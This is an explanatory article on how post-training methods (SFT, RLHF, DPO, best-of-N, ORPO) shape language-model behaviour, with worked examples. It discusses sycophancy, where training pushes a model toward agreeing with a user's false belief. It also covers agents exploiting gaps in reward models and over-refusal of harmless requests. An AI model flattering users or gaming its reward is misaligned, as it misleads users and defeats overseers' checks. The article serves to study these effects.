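# How human feedback and other training methods shape the behaviour of language models

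## How a language model is turned into an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Its developers train it in two phases. During *pretraining*, the network processes trillions of tokens from web pages, papers and code, and an algorithm slightly adjusts its numerical weights to reduce its errors in predicting the next token. The result is a *base model*. All later training is called *post-training*, and it turns the base model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude.

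The best-known form of post-training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF has been credited with making modern assistants helpful, but also blamed for their flattery and sameness. It is still disputed how much RLHF itself causes these traits, rather than the data or the base model.

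### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues documents. In a simple example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might respond with the same question about Germany, and then about Italy. This is a sensible way to continue a list of quiz questions.

A base model's continuation can wander off the subject. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation started with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida and an executive order on faith-based organisations, and ended in encyclopedia boilerplate about the calendar year 2009. Given the same opening, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped. Both responses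 included the correct name, but only Tülu 3's kept to answering the implied question.

OpenAI's researchers saw the same behaviour in GPT-3, their large base model from 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and picked none of them. The prompts were hand-picked, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. A user can raise the odds further by putting a few worked examples before the question, which makes an answer the most likely continuation. So the ability is often there but unreliable by default, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from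 "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely".

### The classic pipeline

Developers usually start with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the base model is trained to reproduce them. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but developers usually count only its errors on the answer, so that it learns to write replies and not users' questions. A fixed template marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. SFT alone produces a recognisable assistant.

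Imitation has weaknesses, though. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the SFT objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate the poor examples in the data along with the good ones. An example answer shows the model one thing to do, but not what to avoid.

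To collect comparisons, the developer samples several answers to one prompt from the current model and shows them to a rater, who picks the better of two or ranks the whole set. The records of these choices are called *preference data*. Raters find comparing answers easier than scoring them. What a rater means by a score of 6 tends to drift, while judgements about which answer is better stay fairly stable. Comparing answers is also easier than writing them, since a person can recognise a good answer that they could not have written.

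No developer can afford to have a person judge every answer the model writes in training, so a *reward model* stands in for the raters. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with its output layer replaced, so that it gives a prompt and answer a single number. To fit those numbers to the raters' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

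$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater preferred A and about 1.31 if the rater preferred B. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' Elo ratings determines the predicted odds of a win. Because only the differences between scores affect the predictions, adding ten to every score would change none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that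 the human-written answers averaged zero.

The next step is reinforcement learning, which runs as a loop without human involvement. The model in training, called the *policy*, receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores the answer as a whole. An algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the classic method) then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

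A policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score would soon find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty* from the score when the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero for an answer that is as likely as before and 2.3β for one that has become ten times as likely. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Later methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) serve much the same purpose without a separate reward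 model.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Most of these methods predate chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward. A person watched pairs of video clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers allowed for human error by assuming that a rater picks at random 10% of the time.

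In the same experiments, agents exploited gaps in the reward model, a problem that persists in the field. This happened when the team collected all its comparisons at the start, which left the reward model capturing only part of the task. In the video game Pong, an agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced rallies that repeated endlessly.

Stiennon and colleagues next used human feedback to train models to summarise posts on the forum site Reddit. In an earlier attempt at summarisation, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, so the team worked much more closely with its raters. It trained them with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. The rate reached 77%, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. The team gathered 64,832 comparisons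 of summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only supervised training, the figure was 43%.

Part of that gain came from the feedback-trained models learning to write longer summaries. For the larger 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training. After correction for length, raters still preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Uncorrected win rates, in this study and in later ones, may therefore partly reflect length.

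Ouyang and colleagues used the recipe to train InstructGPT to follow many kinds of instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and took most of its prompts from customers experimenting with its models. It used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for SFT and another 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each of the reward model prompts, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning run took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

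The InstructGPT results made RLHF famous. Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Raters who had contributed no training data showed about the same preference for InstructGPT, so its appeal was not limited to the 40 people who had. Those 40 agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

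InstructGPT's failures are more informative about the causes of its behaviour. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several reasons. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it said that no one could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and that it gave the sock answer because too few training prompts contained false premises. InstructGPT also followed most harmful requests, and when told to be toxic it was more toxic than GPT-3. Raters had put helpfulness first when producing the training data, which may explain this. None of these explanations involves the reinforcement learning algorithm. If they are right, the same algorithm with other instructions and prompts would have produced an assistant that behaved differently.

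When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained the model using the same method as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

### Post-training in 2026

Preference training is now one stage among several. Lambert divides current practice into SFT, preference tuning (RLHF and related methods), and reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where the reward comes from a check, such as running a unit test or comparing the output with a known answer, rather than from a preference. The third has grown fastest. In its best-known demonstration, described by Türkoğlu (2026) in *Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from a base model with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

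Leading companies publish little about their training, so the clearest view of a whole pipeline comes from open projects. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and *checkpoints* (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training a family of models. These models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training. Those nine days include repeated runs of each stage to find good settings, so the published method is partly the result of a search.

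Human raters have also become less central. Part of Olmo 3's preference data consists of 125,000 pairs labelled by a rule of thumb, which counted an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). For another part, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers. This is *AI feedback*, in which a model's verdict replaces a person's. In a newer variant, the judge works from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for the prompt. The judge assesses each criterion, and training combines the results into one reward (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. Some developers also train against a *constitution*, a written statement of how the model should behave.

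Several of the newest pipelines train specialist models and then a single student that learns from all of them. *Motif 3* (2026) first trains a general SFT model, then seven specialists for different domains, and finally the student. The student writes its own answers, and the relevant specialist supplies the probability it would have given each token. This last stage uses no reward and no KL penalty to a reference model. Lambert lists Kimi K3 with nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 with more than ten. The student can presumably pick up a habit from preference training that only one of its specialists underwent, so it is hard to give a yes-or-no answer on whether the finished model was trained with RLHF.

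Outsiders can find out little about how much preference data shapes closed models. The training section of Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training in one sentence, about aligning behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution. The card separately notes that crowd workers help with "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model confirms that preference data played a part in reinforcement learning, but neither document makes clear how large a part.

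### The behaviours at issue

*Answer quality* usually means the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, as judged by people or a strong model. It therefore measures how much the judge likes the answers, which can differ from how good they are. Answer length is the best-documented reason for this difference, but not the only one.

*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief they have expressed. InstructGPT's answer to a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating looks similar, but an assistant can accept a false premise simply because its training included few trick questions. A test for sycophancy has to change the user's stated opinion and check whether the answer changes with it.

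*Output diversity* is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, in wording or in meaning. Ten paraphrases of one argument, for example, differ a good deal in wording but hardly at all in meaning.

Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, but it typically also causes *over-refusal*, where the model declines harmless ones. A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so that rate alone is not very informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

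The last behaviour is *generalisation*, or how a model acts in situations unlike its training data. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summariser did nearly as well as human reference summaries on news articles it had never trained on. Both models generalised well, but for assistants that act on their own with software tools, the worry is that good behaviour in training will not carry over to situations unlike any training example.

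### Five things that vary at once

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a model's final behaviour depends on the underlying model, the fine-tuning data and the alignment method. For tracing causes it helps to divide the list more finely, into five factors:

1. The *base model*, including what its pretraining text contained. Olmo 3's developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the late part of pretraining, so even a "base" model may have had some practice as an assistant. They also warn that if test questions leak into pretraining, a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a correct one.
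2. The *data*: which prompts, and which answers to them.
3. The *judge* that decides which answer is better, whether a contractor, a model or a unit test, together with the instructions it follows.
4. The *objective*, i.e. the quantity that training maximises. This is the "method" in the narrow sense, and what separates SFT from RLHF or DPO on paper.
5. The *amount of training*, which covers the number of steps, the computation and how tightly β holds the policy in place.

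Two assistants from different companies will normally differ in all five, and two from the same company may as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The company attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, but an outsider cannot tell which of them caused the improvement.

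In InstructGPT's best comparison, raters preferred the full model to the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time. Both came from the same base model, but the full model's training also used rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, a reward model, a different objective and about twelve times the computation. Even this comparison therefore shows only that these changes helped in combination, not that reinforcement learning was responsible.

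Different kinds of evidence get around this to different degrees.

| Kind of evidence | What it can hold fixed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | All five, by assumption | Whether real training meets the assumptions |
| Studies of raters | The answers that raters see | How far a rater's bias reaches a trained model |
| Experiments comparing methods | Base model and, with care, data and judge | The amount of training, which is hard to match across objectives |
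| Experiments with AI judges in place of people | Base model, prompts and objective | Whether the AI also wrote or revised the answers, which changes the data |
| Open models with a checkpoint after each stage | Base model | Data, judge, objective and amount, which can all change from stage to stage |
| Faults in deployed chatbots | Base model, if two versions share one | Whatever the developer does not disclose |
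| Assistants without preference training | Base model, if a preference-trained sibling exists | Data and objective, which usually change together |

Experiments comparing methods come closest to isolating the effect of the training objective, but even careful ones cannot fully separate it from the effect of the data. In RLHF, the policy trains on answers it has just written (*on-policy data*), while standard DPO trains on a fixed set collected beforehand. Two runs that start from the same base model and the same human comparisons can therefore still learn from different text.

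## What each training method asks the model to do

A training objective is a formula that scores every possible policy. If training always found the best-scoring policy, one could calculate the finished model's behaviour from the formula, the data and the reference model. No real training run finds that policy, but the ideal case still shows what the objective contributes when everything else stays fixed.

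One example will serve for all the methods. A user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. The reference model gives one of three replies, and a reward model scores them:

| Reply | Probability under the reference model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tactful correction | 0.3 | 1 |
| Agreement | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The numbers, which are invented, describe raters who like tact but like agreement more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these raters prefer the tactful correction to the plain one 73% of the time, agreement to the tactful correction 62% of the time, and agreement to the plain correction 82% of the time.

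### Supervised fine-tuning copies the examples

SFT minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy π gives to the example answers. If reply $y$ makes up a share $p(y)$ of the examples for a prompt, the loss for that prompt is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln \pi(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y) \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the examples. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The ideal SFT policy therefore matches the distribution of the examples exactly. If one example in ten agrees with the user about the Great Wall, the model agrees one time in ten. Neither the rewards nor the model's initial probabilities affect the ideal policy.

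*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) illustrates the drawback of copying with a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers about it. With SFT, the only way to prevent that is to choose the examples more carefully.

SFT also doesn't guarantee variety. Most prompts in a fine-tuning set have only one example answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the ideal policy for such a prompt gives that answer a probability of one. A real model's answers still vary somewhat, mainly because it has seen different answers to similar prompts and because training stops early.

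SFT can make bad answers more likely, because nothing in its loss pushes their probability down. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned the small model OPT-350M on only the preferred answers from a set of dialogue comparisons. The rejected answers, which it never trained on, also became more probable, and sometimes ended up more probable than the preferred ones. A base model spreads much of its probability over text that is not a reply, and learning to write replies shifts probability from that text to good and bad replies alike.

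### RLHF reweights the reference model

RLHF replaces the examples with a score. The penalty for each answer, averaged over the answers the policy writes, comes to β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. For a single prompt, the objective is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Take β = 1 in the example. A policy identical to the reference model earns an average reward of 0.6 and pays no penalty, so its total is 0.6. A policy that always agrees earns 1.5 but pays ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, which leaves −0.11. The best policy lies somewhere between the two, and a short derivation finds it. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

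$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this distribution:

$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z.$$

Put this expression into $J$, and the reference probabilities cancel:

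$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term is a constant. The second is β times another KL divergence, this time from $\pi^*$, so it can only lower the total, and it vanishes when the policy equals $\pi^*$. That is the optimum. With β = 1, the arithmetic for the three replies is:

| Reply | Reference probability | $e^{r}$ | Product | Divided by $Z$ = 2.21 |
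|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Tactful correction | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Agreement | 0.2 | 4.48 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Agreement has risen from 0.20 to 0.41, and the total score is 0.79. Halving β to 0.5 squares each exponential factor, and the probabilities become 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. The reference model corrected the user 80% of the time, while the optimal policy does so about 59% of the time at β = 1 and 40% at β = 0.5. Some papers, including that of Dierking and colleagues, write β for the reciprocal, so a larger β in them means a weaker penalty.

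The last form of $J$ also shows that RLHF, like SFT, trains the model to match a distribution. SFT's target is the distribution of what people wrote, while RLHF's is the reference model's own distribution, reweighted to favour answers with high rewards. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, RLHF's target does too, however high the answer's reward.

### Why the target has so little variety

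Dividing the optimal probabilities of two answers $a$ and $b$ removes $Z$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) bases its explanation of lost variety on this ratio. Differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.1, agreement's half-point reward lead over the tactful correction becomes a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Agreement then has 99% of the probability, and the plain correction, once the most common reply, falls below one in a million. At β = 0.001, a value the paper uses to illustrate a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 between two answers becomes a factor of about 22,000.

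Giving every correct answer the same reward makes wrong answers less likely, but it does not change how common the correct answers are relative to each other. Suppose a checker replaces the raters and gives a verifiable reward of 1 to either correction and 0 to agreement. The exponential factor in the ratio between the two corrections is then 1, so they keep their original ratio of five to three at every value of β. Similarly, a correct answer that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer.

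GX-Chen and colleagues showed that swapping the direction of the KL divergence in the RLHF penalty does not prevent a model from collapsing onto a few answers. Under common settings, both versions put most of the target's probability on a single high-reward region, so on their analysis a reinforcement learning algorithm that collapses may be working correctly. The direction is commonly blamed because SFT averages over the examples, so missing any of them greatly increases the loss, while RLHF averages over the policy's own answers, so missing whole regions of the target adds little to it.

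*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a more basic cause, the goal of maximising average reward. Without a penalty, the best policy in the example always agrees, and the KL term only counteracts that pressure. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to a policy that gives answers with probabilities proportional to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good but rare answers. In the checker example, adding β ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51β, to the tactful correction's reward would make the two corrections equally likely.

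How much variety survives under a KL penalty depends on the size of β relative to the gaps between rewards, so a developer who wants varied answers has to look at both. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak because a nonzero probability can still be too small for users to notice, as it is for the plain correction at β = 0.1.

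### DPO reaches the same target without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run the derivation backwards. The optimum expresses a policy in terms of a reward, but the rearranged version expresses a reward in terms of a policy:

$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z.$$

This looks useless at first, since $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it for a real model. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\ln Z$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the predicted chance of the rater's choice becomes

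$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

The DPO loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded comparisons. It has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, but minimizing it adjusts the policy's own probabilities.

In the example, DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy. Raters prefer agreement to the tactful correction 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5. With β = 1, DPO therefore has to multiply the ratio of agreement's probability to the tactful correction's by $e^{0.5}$ ≈ 1.65. That ratio was two thirds in the reference model, so it becomes 1.10, which matches RLHF's probabilities of 0.405 and 0.369. The comparisons with the plain correction determine the remaining probabilities.

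For this to hold in general, the raters' choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there must be enough comparisons to connect all the answers and estimate the preferences accurately. The two runs must use the same β and reference model, and each must reach its exact optimum. The policy must be able to represent the ideal probabilities, and RLHF's reward model must be able to represent the raters' preferences.

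Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that DPO can lower the average reward when the policy is too rigid. Their toy model gives three answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. It has a single adjustable number, and raising that number makes the first answer more likely and the second, best answer less likely. Most of the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, and DPO raises the number to fit them. This makes the best answer rarer and lowers the average reward below its starting value, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. RLHF with the same policy would lower the number, because it maximises average reward directly.

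A language model has billions of adjustable numbers but far more possible answers, so some rigidity remains. This can hurt either DPO or RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) found that RLHF can do better than DPO when the policy is the weaker component, but is vulnerable when the reward model is weaker. The paper describes the policy's task as harder than the reward model's at a given model size, which would favour RLHF.

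Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under a further condition. They say that if the reference model strongly disfavours an answer that raters prefer, DPO can produce a policy that still favours the rejected one. This happens in the example at β = 3, where the optimal policy still gives the plain correction more often than the tactful one, although raters prefer tact 73% of the time. But RLHF's optimum has the same feature, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and with full Bradley-Terry data the two optima are identical. A large β causes the problem in both methods, so the problem is not evidence that their ideal targets differ.

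### How DPO can make a preferred answer rarer

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two answers, and it ignores what happens to all the others. Suppose the only comparison in the data is between the two corrections, and the tactful one won. Before training, the probabilities are 0.5 for plain, 0.3 for tactful and 0.2 for agreement, and the loss at β = 1 is 0.69. Here are two policies that training might reach:

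| Policy | Plain correction | Tactful correction | Agreement | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

Both policies make the tactful correction four times as likely as the plain one, so they have the same loss. But Policy B gives the preferred answer less often than before, and three times out of four it agrees with the user's false belief, a kind of reply no rater ever saw.

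Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and show that it happens in practice. They trained small models to respond to a statement with a single word, using DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Some displacement is harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", it almost stopped writing "Yes", but the probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes".

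In their explanation, a token's probability depends on how well its vector, a list of numbers the model holds for that token, lines up with the model's internal state. A DPO update pushes that state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". The two vectors have much in common, presumably including whatever marks an answer as negative. Subtraction cancels these shared parts, and the remainder can point towards "Yes". For longer answers, a similar overlap in the model's internal states has the same effect, so the more alike the two answers are, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose.

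When Razin and colleagues used preference data to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly prevented the fall, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

An answer's probability can fall even when training works as intended. In the original example, the tactful correction beats the plain one, but the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 cuts its probability from 0.30 to 0.01 because agreement scores higher. In likelihood displacement, by contrast, no judgement supports the answers that gain probability. RLHF has some protection against this because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. If the policy drifted towards agreement, the reward model would score that agreement too, although the score might be inaccurate.

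### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling also uses a reward model, but without any further training. The reference model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In the example, agreement has the highest score, so the user sees it whenever at least one answer agrees. With four answers, the chance that none agrees is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so best-of-4 gives agreement 59% of the time. It gives the plain correction only if all four answers are plain corrections, which has a probability of 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. It gives the tactful correction the remaining 35% of the time. These figures are close to those for RLHF at β = 0.5.

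Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while RLHF also depends on how far apart they are. If agreement scored 1.01 instead of 1.5, best-of-4 would still choose it 59% of the time, but under RLHF at β = 1 the probability of agreement would fall from 41% to 29%. Best-of-N also cannot make any answer more than N times as likely as it was. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe it as a reweighting by rank. With many distinct answers and N = 4, the highest-ranked become four times as likely and those ranked in the middle become half as likely.

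Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) corrected, in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, the formula that researchers had long used to measure how far best-of-N moves a model. They showed that ln N − (N − 1)/N is an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference model, not its exact value. For N = 4 the formula gives 0.64, while the true figure in the example is 0.56. At that distance best-of-4 reaches an average reward of 1.23, and RLHF with β = 0.5 reaches 1.22 at a distance of 0.54, so neither is clearly more efficient.

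Generating N answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so developers sometimes fine-tune a model on the answers the reward model scores highest instead, as Meta did for Llama 2. The training objective is plain SFT, but the examples reflect the reward model's preferences. A model trained this way can end up very close to RLHF's optimum without any reinforcement learning.

### Conditional training and ORPO

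In *conditional training*, a model learns from both good and bad text, with each piece labelled as one or the other. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, automatically scored every sentence or line of their pretraining text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The model then learned to predict the markers and text together in the usual way. To use the model, one gives it the "good" marker and lets it continue.

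If the example's replies came from the reference model and the threshold were 0.5, the plain correction would carry the "bad" marker and the other two replies the "good" one. After a "good" marker, the ideal model gives the tactful correction with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and agreement with probability 0.4. These probabilities don't depend on how far above the threshold each reply scores. If the "good" marker were instead attached at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, the model's answers after "good" would follow the RLHF optimum exactly. *Reward-weighted regression*, which Korbak and colleagues also tested, leads to a similar formula by weighting the loss on each piece of text by $e^{r/\beta}$.

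In the ideal case, deleting the bad text would have the same result as labelling it, but conditional training, which uses the labels, still lets the model learn facts and language from that text. Across three tests (offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code), conditional training gave the most consistently good trade-off between clean output and general ability. On offensive language, it cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The models had only 124 million parameters, and software scored their output instead of human raters.

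ORPO, from Hong and colleagues, combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Its loss is

$$-\ln P(y_w) \;-\; \lambda\ln\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)},$$

where $P(y)$ is an average probability per token, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred answer. The second lowers the odds of the rejected answer relative to the preferred one, which supplies the downward push that SFT lacks. The weight λ is small, between 0.1 and 0.25 in the larger models that Hong and colleagues trained.

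ORPO has no reference model. If each reply in the example is one token and every pair is compared equally often, agreement makes up 48% of the preferred answers, and the ideal ORPO policy gives it a probability of about 0.48. The original probability of 0.2 does not affect this result. Only the data and the length of training can keep a real ORPO model near its starting point.

Side by side, the ideal policies are:

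| Method | Plain correction | Tactful correction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SFT | share in the examples | share in the examples | share in the examples |
| RLHF, or DPO under its assumptions, β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| RLHF, or DPO under its assumptions, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Conditional training, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
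| ORPO, small λ | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Every method that uses the reward makes the model more sycophantic here, because these raters reward agreement. If they gave agreement a score of −1 instead, RLHF at β = 1 would cut the rate of agreement to 5%.

### Limited data, imperfect optimisation and new prompts

The formulas assume that the win rate for every pair of answers is known. In a real data set, a typical pair appears once, with one winner. The observed win rate is then 100%, so DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two answers, whatever the value of β. Fisch and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Yang and colleagues, showed that this can leave even preferred answers with a probability near zero. Fitting a reward model to the same comparison also pushes the two answers' scores apart, but the scores are finite once training stops, so the KL penalty can counterbalance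 them.

PPO approximates the ideal RLHF policy only if it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model, as Shapira and colleagues note. It also learns only from answers that the policy generates. If an answer starts with a probability of one in a million and has a reward 15 points above the rest, the formula makes it the most common answer at β = 1. But a run that draws 100,000 answers to that prompt has only about a 10% chance of producing it even once. Missing rare answers can prevent the model from learning strange ones that the reward model overrates, but it can also prevent the model from learning good ones.

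In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used about 240 training runs on shared code to test how much the exact loss matters in practice. On school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of the alternatives to DPO, including ORPO, did significantly better than DPO. One variant, SimPO, did significantly worse, but it came first among the methods tested at 7 billion parameters, where SFT came last. None of the ideal formulas includes model size. The results may not carry over to flattery or refusals, because mathematics problems have right answers.

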